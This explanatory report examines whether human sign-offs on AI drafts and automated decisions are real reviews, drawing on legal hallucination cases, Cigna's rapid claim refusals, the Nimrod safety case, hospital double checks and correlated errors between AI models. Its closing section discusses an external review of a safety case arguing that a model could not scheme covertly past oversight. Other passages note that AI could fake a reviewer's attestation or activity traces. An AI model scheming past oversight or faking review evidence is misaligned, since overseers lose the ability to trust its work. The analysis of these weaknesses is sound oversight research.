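Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

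The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, although he may still add cases.

Neither the rise nor the fall is much evidence about certification. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions. To judge a certificate, one would also need to know how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and got right. Suppose the number of AI-assisted filings doubles while the share with invented citations falls by a third. The number of bad filings then rises by a third, even though lawyers are checking better or using better tools.

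AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and free software can check a citation in seconds.

Charlotin credits the recent fall largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem overall. But errors may also be shifting to kinds that courts are less likely to notice. Elrod writes that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from a client's earlier filings. A citation checker can't find a dropped argument, and only a lawyer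 who knows the client and the case is likely to notice one.

### Sanctions and bad corrections

Appeals courts have continued to punish lawyers whose filings contain invented cases. In 2026 the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers over more than two dozen fake citations, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. The Tenth Circuit sanctioned another lawyer over seven citations that ChatGPT invented, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*. She said she hadn't meant to mislead anyone, but the court's test for sanctions doesn't require bad faith.

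The corrections lawyers filed after being caught are better evidence of how much attention they paid. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants pointed out fabricated quotations in the other side's brief. The lawyers responsible admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version the next day, which removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) reports another corrected brief that contained further fake cases.

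These lawyers knew that an opponent and a judge would examine the new version closely. If that didn't make them open the cases, having to sign a certificate too probably wouldn't have either. But they are extreme examples, and lawyers who checked properly because of a certificate wouldn't appear in the news or in Charlotin's database.

### Robo-signing

People signed documents they hadn't checked long before language models could write them. In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. Lenders usually proved the debt with an affidavit, in which an employee swore that they personally knew the borrower's file. After the 2008 housing crash, lenders needed enormous numbers of these affidavits.

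Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute in a 160-hour month. He admitted that he didn't read the affidavits in full or sign them in front of a notary, although they stated otherwise. Each affidavit looked normal by itself. The practice came to light because lawyers defending homeowners questioned him under oath about how he did his job.

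GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large lenders soon halted foreclosures. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Much of that was relief for borrowers, such as reduced debts, and the settlement also covered other abuses, so the total doesn't measure the cost of the false signatures alone.

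Lenders argued that the underlying facts were mostly right, because most of the borrowers had fallen behind. A drug company could make the same argument for unread AI drafts if most of them were good. But courts relied on the affidavits to identify the cases in which the facts were wrong, and an employee who signs one a minute can't catch those cases.

### Liability, attention and evidence

An attestation can assign liability, prompt the signer to pay attention, and give others evidence of what the signer did. Organisations tend to assume that one signature does all three.

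Attestation assigns liability fairly well. Courts can usually tell who signed a brief, and they can punish that person without proof of bad faith. The US rules on electronic signatures in drug manufacturing also hold people responsible for what they sign. Even when a signer hasn't read the document, liability gives the next signer a reason to read theirs. But someone has to discover the error first, and a drug specification has no opposing lawyer who is paid to look for errors, as a court filing does.

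The evidence that signing a statement makes people behave better is poor. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues published *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, which reported that people lied less on a form if they signed an honesty statement at the top instead of the bottom. Government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 the original team and two other researchers reported that they had found no effect in five experiments that varied the method, or in a 1,235-person direct replication of one of the original experiments.

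The following year, the blog Data Colada showed that someone had almost certainly fabricated data in the original paper's largest experiment, which used mileage figures from car insurance customers. The journal then retracted the paper.

The experiments compared two places to sign and didn't test signing against not signing, so they don't prove that signatures have no effect. They also measured honesty about facts people already knew, whereas a reviewer has to find errors they don't know about, which even an honest person can fail to do. The closest evidence is Liu and Wu's experiment, in which telling doctors they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy.

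A signature's main weakness is that it gives little evidence of what the signer did. LoDuca's signature looked the same as it would have if he had read every case. A better attestation would contain claims that someone else could check.

### Three wordings for an AI-drafted specification

Suppose a chemist has to approve the AI-drafted specification for the heart tablet, which requires 75% of the drug to dissolve in 45 minutes. The company could ask for one of three statements:

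- **Approval only.** "Reviewed and approved."
- **A list of checks.** "Limits compared with the development report: yes. Tests for all known toxic contaminants present: yes. References opened: yes."
- **A reasoned statement.** "I checked the dissolution limit against the development report and corrected the sampling time. The weakest point is the 75% limit, because the report covers only three trial batches."

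| Wording | Signing without review | What AI could do | How someone could expose a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | Takes seconds | Nothing left to write | An admission, or an error too obvious to miss |
| List of checks | Takes under a minute | Fill in every answer | Repeating a check and getting a different result |
| Reasoned statement | Hard without help | Write all of it from the draft and its sources | Opening the sources, comparing versions or questioning the signer |

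"Reviewed and approved" is nearly worthless as evidence because it doesn't say what the review involved. LoDuca could have signed it truthfully.

The list of checks is almost as easy to fake, since the chemist can tick "yes" all the way down. But it can prompt an honest reviewer to look for something the draft leaves out, if experts wrote the list without relying on the draft. The company can make the list harder to complete carelessly by replacing the ticks with blanks to fill in. If the chemist has to enter the lowest result from the trial tablets and its page number, a colleague can check the entry in a minute.

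The reasoned statement would once have been clearly the best option, because a chemist who hadn't read the specification would have struggled to name its weakest point. Now that chemist can give an AI system the draft and the development report and ask it to write the statement in the first person. The system can even suggest a small correction, so that the version history contains a real change. The result might be more convincing than what a careful but hurried chemist would write, so a company that rewards well-written statements could encourage people to fake them.

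It is still the best of the three for important limits because it gives a questioner somewhere to start. A manager could pick a few approvals at random and ask each chemist, without warning or notes, to explain the weakest point. Questions like these exposed Stephan's signing practice and the missing verification in *Fletcher*.

The company wouldn't have to question people often. Suppose it picks 5% of approvals at random, and a chemist signs 100 specifications a year without reading them. The chance that it picks none of them is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If the questions expose an unread document only half the time, the chemist has about an 8% chance of going undetected all year. At the same detection rate, a chemist who skips just five documents a year has about an 88% chance.

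The manager can question the chemist to find out whether they understand the document, but the manager has to know enough to judge the answers. The chemist who trusted the glycerin supplier's certificate could explain that specification fluently and satisfy a manager who trusts such certificates too.

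## Audit trails: the Cigna claim reviews

Software can record what every reviewer did, so a manager does not have to rely on questioning a few signers and judging their answers. The best-known dispute over such a record involves the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors were approving the output of simple matching software rather than AI drafts, but they had much the same job as a document reviewer, since a computer proposed each decision and a qualified person signed it.

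### How the system sorted claims

When an insurer considers refusing a claim on medical grounds, a nurse usually screens it and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, decides. Former executives told ProPublica that this process could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay small bills without looking at them.

A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", let Cigna's medical directors refuse claims quickly. Cigna listed the diagnoses that justified each test or treatment, and software compared the codes on each bill with the list. It paid the claims that matched and sent the others to the medical directors, who refused them in batches with an electronic signature. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

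The savings depended on quick reviews. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so a conventional review would probably have cost more than it saved.

The doctor's signature should have required much more than a click. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine patient records, read the coverage policy and use medical judgement. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said its refusals were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

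In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter cited the patient's records, but the decision was still wrong, so spending more time on the claim might not have been enough.

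### Where the 1.2 seconds came from

The figure came from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, according to a follow-up article by ProPublica. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. Neither article shows the calculation behind the average.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the doctors together spent 100 hours on 300,000 refusals over two months. That is too little time for a proper look at most of the claims, though some may have had one. The average would also be 1.2 seconds if the doctors had spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the others.

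The number of refusals is harder to explain away than the average review time. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even working only on claims for eight hours every weekday, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each one. Anyone could calculate this by counting signatures, without timing the reviews.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms or AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that the medical directors who review the rest have no incentive to refuse claims. The patient has already had the treatment, and the doctor who billed for it can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code.

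In a May 2025 court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

A doctor who has seen the same mismatch hundreds of times may not need to reread the policy, and could reasonably make one decision about 50 identical claims. But a doctor who looks only at the codes the software has already compared adds very little to the software's answer, because the patient's file might contain a reason to pay that the codes don't show.

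### The lawsuit and the state laws

Cigna customers sued in California in July 2023, saying their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did make the decisions, using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading of the plans in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

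At that stage of a case, the judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that the 1.2-second figure was correct. He also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. Three of the six plaintiffs couldn't challenge PxDx, because Cigna sends a particular letter after each PxDx refusal and had not sent that letter for any of their claims.

One of the other three left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by 24 August, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). These documents may settle how long the doctors spent reviewing claims. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and neither case had gone to trial as of that filing.

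State legislatures have moved faster. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws in 2026 on insurers' use of AI, in addition to six with earlier laws. Since Cigna denies that PxDx uses AI, a law limited to AI might not apply to it. Arizona's *HB 2175* avoids this problem by requiring a medical director, since July 2026, to review each refusal on medical grounds individually, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

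Washington's law is more specific about what the reviewer must examine, including the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An auditor could then check, for example, whether the reviewer had opened the history. But according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), the law covers requests for approval before treatment, whereas PxDx dealt with bills afterwards.

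Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), due to take effect in January 2027, requires insurers' AI systems to keep audit logs and requires a qualified person to review and approve each medical refusal. It sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't specify what the logs must show about the reviewer.

### Forty minutes and eight hours

A minimum review time would have limited value because a time record can show that a review was too short to be real, but not that a longer one was careful. Suppose an engineer has to approve the 208-page nuclear chapter that Everstar's AI tool drafted. At an assumed 400 words a page, the chapter has 83,200 words, and reading it once at 240 words a minute takes 347 minutes, or nearly six hours.

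If the log shows that the engineer first opened the file 40 minutes before approving it, they would have had to read 2,080 words a minute to finish it in that time. A fast reader, at 400 words a minute, would need almost three and a half hours. The engineer may have an innocent explanation, such as having read a printed copy or having already reviewed a version that differed by only ten pages. Without one, the company can be confident that nobody read the whole chapter.

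An approval logged eight hours after an engineer opened a chapter shows only that the file was open. The engineer could have opened it at nine, spent the day in meetings and signed at five. Software that counts only the minutes with mouse or keyboard activity would exclude the time in meetings, but it would still count time spent scrolling without reading.

Even eight hours of actual reading might not be enough for a proper check. Reading the chapter once would leave the engineer just over two hours. If the chapter contains 100 important numbers and each takes three minutes to find in its source, checking them would take five hours.

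A drug company may be unable to do even the 40-minute calculation, because the rules don't require it to log when someone opens a file.

### Traces other than time

A document system can record much more than time. The table gives six kinds of trace that a reviewer might leave.

| Trace | What it shows | How it can appear without a real review | What a low value means if the draft is good |
|---|---|---|---|
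| Pages opened | The reviewer could have read them | Scrolling to the end | Unread pages, unless the reviewer used another copy |
| Source documents consulted | The reviewer could have compared them with the draft | Clicking every link | Unchecked claims, unless the reviewer already knew the sources |
| Comments | Someone responded to a passage | Stock remarks, or comments written by an AI system | Possibly nothing to say |
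| Edits | Someone changed the text | Habitual changes to wording | Possibly nothing to correct |
| Rejected passages | Someone refused part of the draft | Rejecting sound text to look careful | Possibly nothing to reject |
| Questions to the author | Someone wanted an explanation | Asking the same question about every draft | Possibly a draft that explains itself |

Pages opened and sources consulted are the best traces for finding unread documents, because a reviewer needs to open pages and consult sources even when the draft is good. For example, a reviewer of the heart tablet's specification has to look at the trial results to know whether the 75% limit is right. A chemist who ran the trials may remember the results without looking, but the company can ask about that.

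The number of comments, edits and rejections depends on the draft as well as the reviewer. A careful reviewer of an excellent draft may leave none, so a company shouldn't require a minimum. They are more useful when somebody reads them rather than just counting them. Writing "the report covers three batches, not five" would require a person or an AI system to compare the draft with the report, whereas "please clarify" could apply to any paragraph.

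A rejected passage is stronger evidence than an edit if the reviewer records a reason that a colleague can check.

A reviewer's questions to the author are harder to interpret when AI wrote the draft. The employee who requested the draft may paste a question into the AI system and send back its answer. The record then looks like a discussion between two experts, although only one person has thought about the question. An answer such as "I don't know, I'll ask the laboratory" would be better evidence that somebody was trying to find out.

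The order of the traces can also help. A chemist might open the page with the 75% limit, then the trial results in the development report, and then ask why the limit isn't 85%. A chemist is less likely to do this out of habit than to make three unrelated clicks. An AI agent using the chemist's account could still produce the same sequence, so a company would need to know which actions came from a person.

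All six traces are poor at revealing omissions. Even a log of whether reviewers opened a separate list of required tests would show only that they could have noticed a gap.

### Evidence from software reviews

Software companies have plenty of these records because programmers usually review each other's changes in systems that log every comment and approval. The logged time often runs from submission to approval, so a change approved after 20 hours may have waited in a queue for all but the last two minutes.

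Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite research in which AI-written changes needed more rounds of review than human-written ones. This is some evidence that reviewers weren't just approving whatever they received. But bad code needs more rounds than good code even when reviewers are equally careful, and the number of rounds doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

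Another study they cite is more useful for judging traces. Reviewers with AI help reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones. A manager who counted comments would have thought these reviews more thorough, even though they were no better at finding serious defects.

Reviewers may not find the errors during the activity that is easiest to record. Kamalı and colleagues describe an older study by Votta of formal inspections, in which reviewers prepared alone and then met to discuss the code. They found most of the defects while preparing, so minutes of the meeting would have recorded only the less productive part of the review.

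Software companies could test which traces matter, because faults in approved code often appear within weeks. They could compare changes that reviewers approved in two minutes with similar changes that took thirty, and count the later faults in each group. A drug maker would find this much harder, since a slightly wrong limit may never cause harm that anyone connects to the specification.

### When reviewers know they are timed

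Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on each decision, and its managers used these records to measure productivity. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) gives the account of Debby Day, a medical director there for nearly 15 years. Day read guidelines, studies and patients' records before refusing a claim, and completed fewer cases than many of her colleagues. She said that in late 2020 her bosses told her to work faster or risk being fired, and that some colleagues kept pace by refusing requests quickly.

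Day did find errors by working more slowly. In one file, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of the newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction almost certainly prevented a refusal. This is one former employee's account, and it concerns nurse-screened cases, not PxDx. But it shows how a time record can make a careful reviewer look like a poor performer.

A minimum review time would encourage reviewers to leave files open until the time had passed, and honest reviewers who finished early would have to wait. The record would then be much less useful for exposing unread documents, because nobody would approve anything after only 40 minutes.

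A company can reduce both problems by keeping review times out of pay and performance targets, and using them only to choose which approvals to ask about. Reviewers may still leave files open to avoid being asked, but the number of approvals is harder to disguise. If a chemist signs 40 specifications of 20 pages each in one day, reading them all once at the speed above would take about 22 hours.

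### Objections to monitoring staff

Time records can be unfair to individuals. People read at different speeds, some use software that reads text aloud, and others work better on paper. An expert may need ten minutes for a familiar document that takes a new colleague an hour. A company should question only review times close to impossible, and it should hear the reviewer's explanation before drawing a conclusion.

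Monitoring can also make reviews worse. A chemist who knows the system records only on-screen activity has a reason to skip the phone call or laboratory visit that would have settled a doubt. People who feel their employer distrusts them may do little beyond what earns them credit in the log.

These objections are strongest against continuous surveillance, such as recording keystrokes or taking screenshots. A company can learn a lot from less intrusive methods. Electronic signatures already carry a date and time, so counting approvals per day requires no new monitoring. Logging which documents a reviewer opened is more intrusive, but it still records the work rather than everything the person does at their desk. It seems justified when an unread document could lead to a patient's death, and much less so for an office memo.

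The records can protect reviewers too. If a chemist has to approve 40 specifications by the end of the day, the count is evidence that the managers who set the workload made a real review impossible. Cigna's scorecards were similar evidence, and the company had them every month, before reporters did. Someone outside the reviewers' line of management should therefore see the figures, because managers who want faster approvals have little reason to object when reviews look too fast.

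## Reviewer independence: the Nimrod safety case and hospital double checks

Cigna's managers could see how fast the doctors worked but also wanted the speed. Appointing an independent reviewer to avoid this conflict does not ensure that the work gets checked. The UK's Ministry of Defence (MOD) had an independent adviser on the safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, and the adviser signed it off without reading any of the reports.

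### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no system for putting it out. The aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated the loss for the defence secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot duct. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But an air force board of inquiry had also identified the duct, and British and American air safety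 agencies agreed with its main conclusions.

The safety case was supposed to find such dangers. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE did the first two of the safety case's three phases and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the duct, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

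### How the approval happened

On paper, the arrangement looked sound. BAE wrote the analysis, the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, and an MOD project team was the customer. Haddon-Cave describes how it failed:

1. BAE analysed an aircraft that its own predecessor companies had designed. It rushed the work and didn't properly assess H73.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.
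3. QinetiQ sent someone it had not briefed adequately, who asked no intelligent questions.
4. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.
5. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, did not read the reports carefully either. It signed off too.
6. The team then assessed the leftover hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

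QinetiQ was a separate company with no obvious reason to protect BAE, but it learned about the work from BAE's own presentation. Its review failed mostly because it did not read the reports, which would probably have shown an attentive reader that the analysis was unfinished.

Reading might not have been enough, though. The project team considered H73 in the last step and still rated it wrongly. Nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and a careful adviser who shared that belief could have reached the same rating.

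The adviser's customer was also under pressure, because the part of the MOD that supported the aircraft had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions. An adviser who refused to sign would have been telling its own customer that an expensive project wasn't finished.

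### The reforms

*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement issued that December, records that the MOD accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. The MOD agreed to create an independent airworthiness authority, now the Military Aviation Authority, and a new system of "duty holders", people personally responsible for aircraft safety. This moved regulation away from the people who ran the aircraft and their budgets.

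Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be written closer to the aircraft. He recommended that the armed services and the regulator write them instead of contractors, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. At the Nimrods' home base, none of those people had helped to write the original safety case, and very few knew that it existed. Outsiders may be less afraid to object, but they can't raise problems they don't know about, such as a leak that only the crews and maintainers have seen.

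Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name could change how reviewers read, because a reviewer checking an argument that an aircraft is safe tends to look for support, while one checking a list of risks has a reason to ask what is missing. Auditors would need to change too, since he found that they tended to examine the process and not the substance.

DE&S, the MOD's equipment organisation, says the review still influences how the ministry approaches safety. This is the ministry's opinion of its own reforms, and it doesn't establish that advisers now read what they sign.

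### Primed checks in hospitals

Many hospitals use a simpler form of independent review, requiring two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

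The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of the doses.

| Second check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second nurse. Suppose a doctor orders 15 mg of a drug per kilogram for a 12 kg child. The right dose is 180 mg, but the first nurse calculates 280 mg, prepares it and asks the second nurse to confirm 280. The second nurse may look at the syringe, see that it contains 280 mg, and sign. In an independent check, the second nurse would start from the doctor's order, calculate 180 mg and only then look at the syringe.

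Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between the required checks and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a second check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. A useful benefit from primed checks is therefore still possible, and 36 independent checks are too few to draw much of a conclusion about independent checking. The time required is clearer, at an average of 6.4 minutes per check. At that rate, the primed checks alone took about 350 hours.

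Where the second check was optional, nurses chose to do one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because something seems wrong gets a more attentive check. But *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, notes that nurses in this hospital were more likely to do optional checks when they weren't multitasking, so calmer conditions may explain some of the difference.

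The two-signature rule seems to encourage priming. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, another study of children's wards, concluded that primed checks had emerged as a practical way to get both signatures, and called the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole check for an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". If Wednesday's dose was wrong, nurses who reason this way repeat the mistake at every shift, much as a drug company can copy a bad limit from one specification to the next.

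Efforts to increase double-checking can improve the records more than the checking itself. Zhao and colleagues describe a US rehabilitation unit that introduced stickers for the second nurse to sign. Documented checks of insulin doses rose from 35% to 72%, but the auditors counted signatures. In a Malaysian unit for newborns, the share of dose calculations checked by a second person fell from 79.3% to 4.7% after retraining and a new written procedure. Nurses often couldn't find a free colleague.

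Another US hospital did better by making the check part of the pause before a procedure. Two-person checks of infusion pump settings rose from zero to 90%, and staff caught four programming errors before they reached a patient. The caught errors are more persuasive than the 90% rate because they show that some of the second checkers were really checking.

Most reviews of AI drafts are primed checks. A chemist who opens the heart tablet's specification sees the 75% limit before forming a view of what it should be. The nuclear industry requires someone other than the designer to verify a design, but that person can be primed too.

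### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the serious errors in a set of documents. If their misses are independent, 9% of the errors get past both reviewers (0.30 × 0.30). Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer misses 30 and the second catches 21 of those.

But reviewers often find the same errors difficult. A correlation measures this on a scale where 0 means that one person's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same errors. If both people miss a share *p* and the correlation is *r*, the share that both miss is:

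p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss an error is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.195, or 19.5%. Out of 100 errors, the second reviewer catches about 10 of the 30 that the first misses, half as many as if the two were independent, even though each reviewer's own miss rate is still 30%.

A less skilled reviewer can therefore be just as useful if they make different mistakes. Someone who misses 65% of errors, independently of the first reviewer, also brings the share of errors that both miss down to 19.5% (0.30 × 0.65). For the glycerin specification, a purchasing manager who has dealt with dishonest suppliers might add more than another chemist with the same training, even though the manager would miss most of the chemical errors.

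Adding similar reviewers helps less than one might expect. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors, three independent reviewers would all miss 2.7% of them. If the misses of each pair of reviewers have a correlation of 0.5, all three would miss about 15% under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial).

Priming presumably makes reviewers' misses more correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, two reviewers would both miss 27.9% of hazards, only slightly less than the 30% one person would miss. A benefit that small would be very hard to detect in a study like Westbrook's. If a person's misses were correlated with an AI system's, the two together would also catch fewer than the 94% of hazards they might otherwise find.

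### A second AI as the reviewer

A company could use one AI model to draft a specification and another to check it. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired on page 180, and it can check every citation. By the earlier estimate, a person would need five hours to compare the 100 important numbers in a nuclear chapter with their sources. An AI system could do it much faster and repeat it whenever the draft changed.

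Hospitals already use machines for part of a double check. Zhao and colleagues describe systems that complete five of the check's seven steps by comparing scanned barcodes with the patient's electronic record.

Priming is also easier to avoid with an AI reviewer than with a human one. A nurse who has heard a colleague's answer can't forget it, but a company can start a new session that contains the source documents without the draft, have the model propose its own limits, and then compare the two sets.

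The second model may still make the same mistake on its own. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice tests. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

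On the first leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where questions had four options, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

This matters for review because a checking model that gives a different limit from the draft gives a person a reason to look, even if both limits are wrong. An error gets through only if both models produce the same wrong limit. Suppose the checking model also fails on half of the limits the drafting model gets wrong (an invented figure). With random wrong answers on the ten-option test, it would approve about 6% of the bad limits. At the agreement rate Kim and colleagues found, it would approve 21%.

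Buying the checking model from another company helps only a little. After adjusting for features such as accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. A buyer also may not know how different two products are. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

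More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Choosing the more accurate models can still make sense. Two models that each miss 30% of errors, with a correlation of 0.2, miss the same 13.2%, while two that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.8, miss the same 8.2%. But the second model in the more accurate pair adds very little, since it only reduces the share of missed errors from 10% to 8.2%.

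Some of the agreement may be harmless. If a test's official answer is wrong, two good models can agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so faulty questions could account for a larger share of their recorded errors. Multiple-choice questions are also unlike document review, and the models in the study are now old.

Litvak's experiment with psychology papers is more encouraging, because the AI systems tended to miss different errors. But Litvak planted those errors, while Kim studied mistakes that models made themselves, which is closer to what happens when one model checks another's draft.

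Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they had also given, and they underrated more accurate models. A company that checks a new drafting model with an older one could therefore get many objections to correct limits.

Tan cites this research and a separate study by Goel and colleagues, which also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. He concludes that agreement between models does not guarantee a correct answer, and that a company has to test how reliable a signal it is. For a specification, the company would need examples with known answers, chosen to include the kinds of error its drafting model makes.

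### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

One recent review shows how people can organise their work so that they don't all think alike. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model since superseded, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes six outsiders' review of the safety case.

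The reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, although some had never worked on a safety case. Each worked about a day a week for three months, which together came to roughly four months of one person's work.

The reviewers worked from public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft of their paper near the end. The reviewers had no description of which Google staff would use the model or what oversight would apply, so they had to infer some of the context. They also wrote their own definition of "severe harm" because DeepMind had not defined it in the safety case.

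Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. Two of them then took separate branches of the argument, looked for flaws in every step and criticised each other's findings. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause harm. Reading alone first let the reviewers form their own views, and the later discussion let them correct each other. They tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' tendency to look for supporting evidence.

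They then wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that part of a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. It is more useful than a list of comments because the safety case's authors can answer it step by step, and a third party can judge whether they succeeded. It is also good evidence that somebody understood the original argument, though an AI system could now help write a counter-case.

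DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. In a counter-case, Barrett and colleagues found that this argument rested on a brief analogy, without worked examples or data. They pointed to a faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike, which got past the normal controls without anyone having to hide anything and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024.

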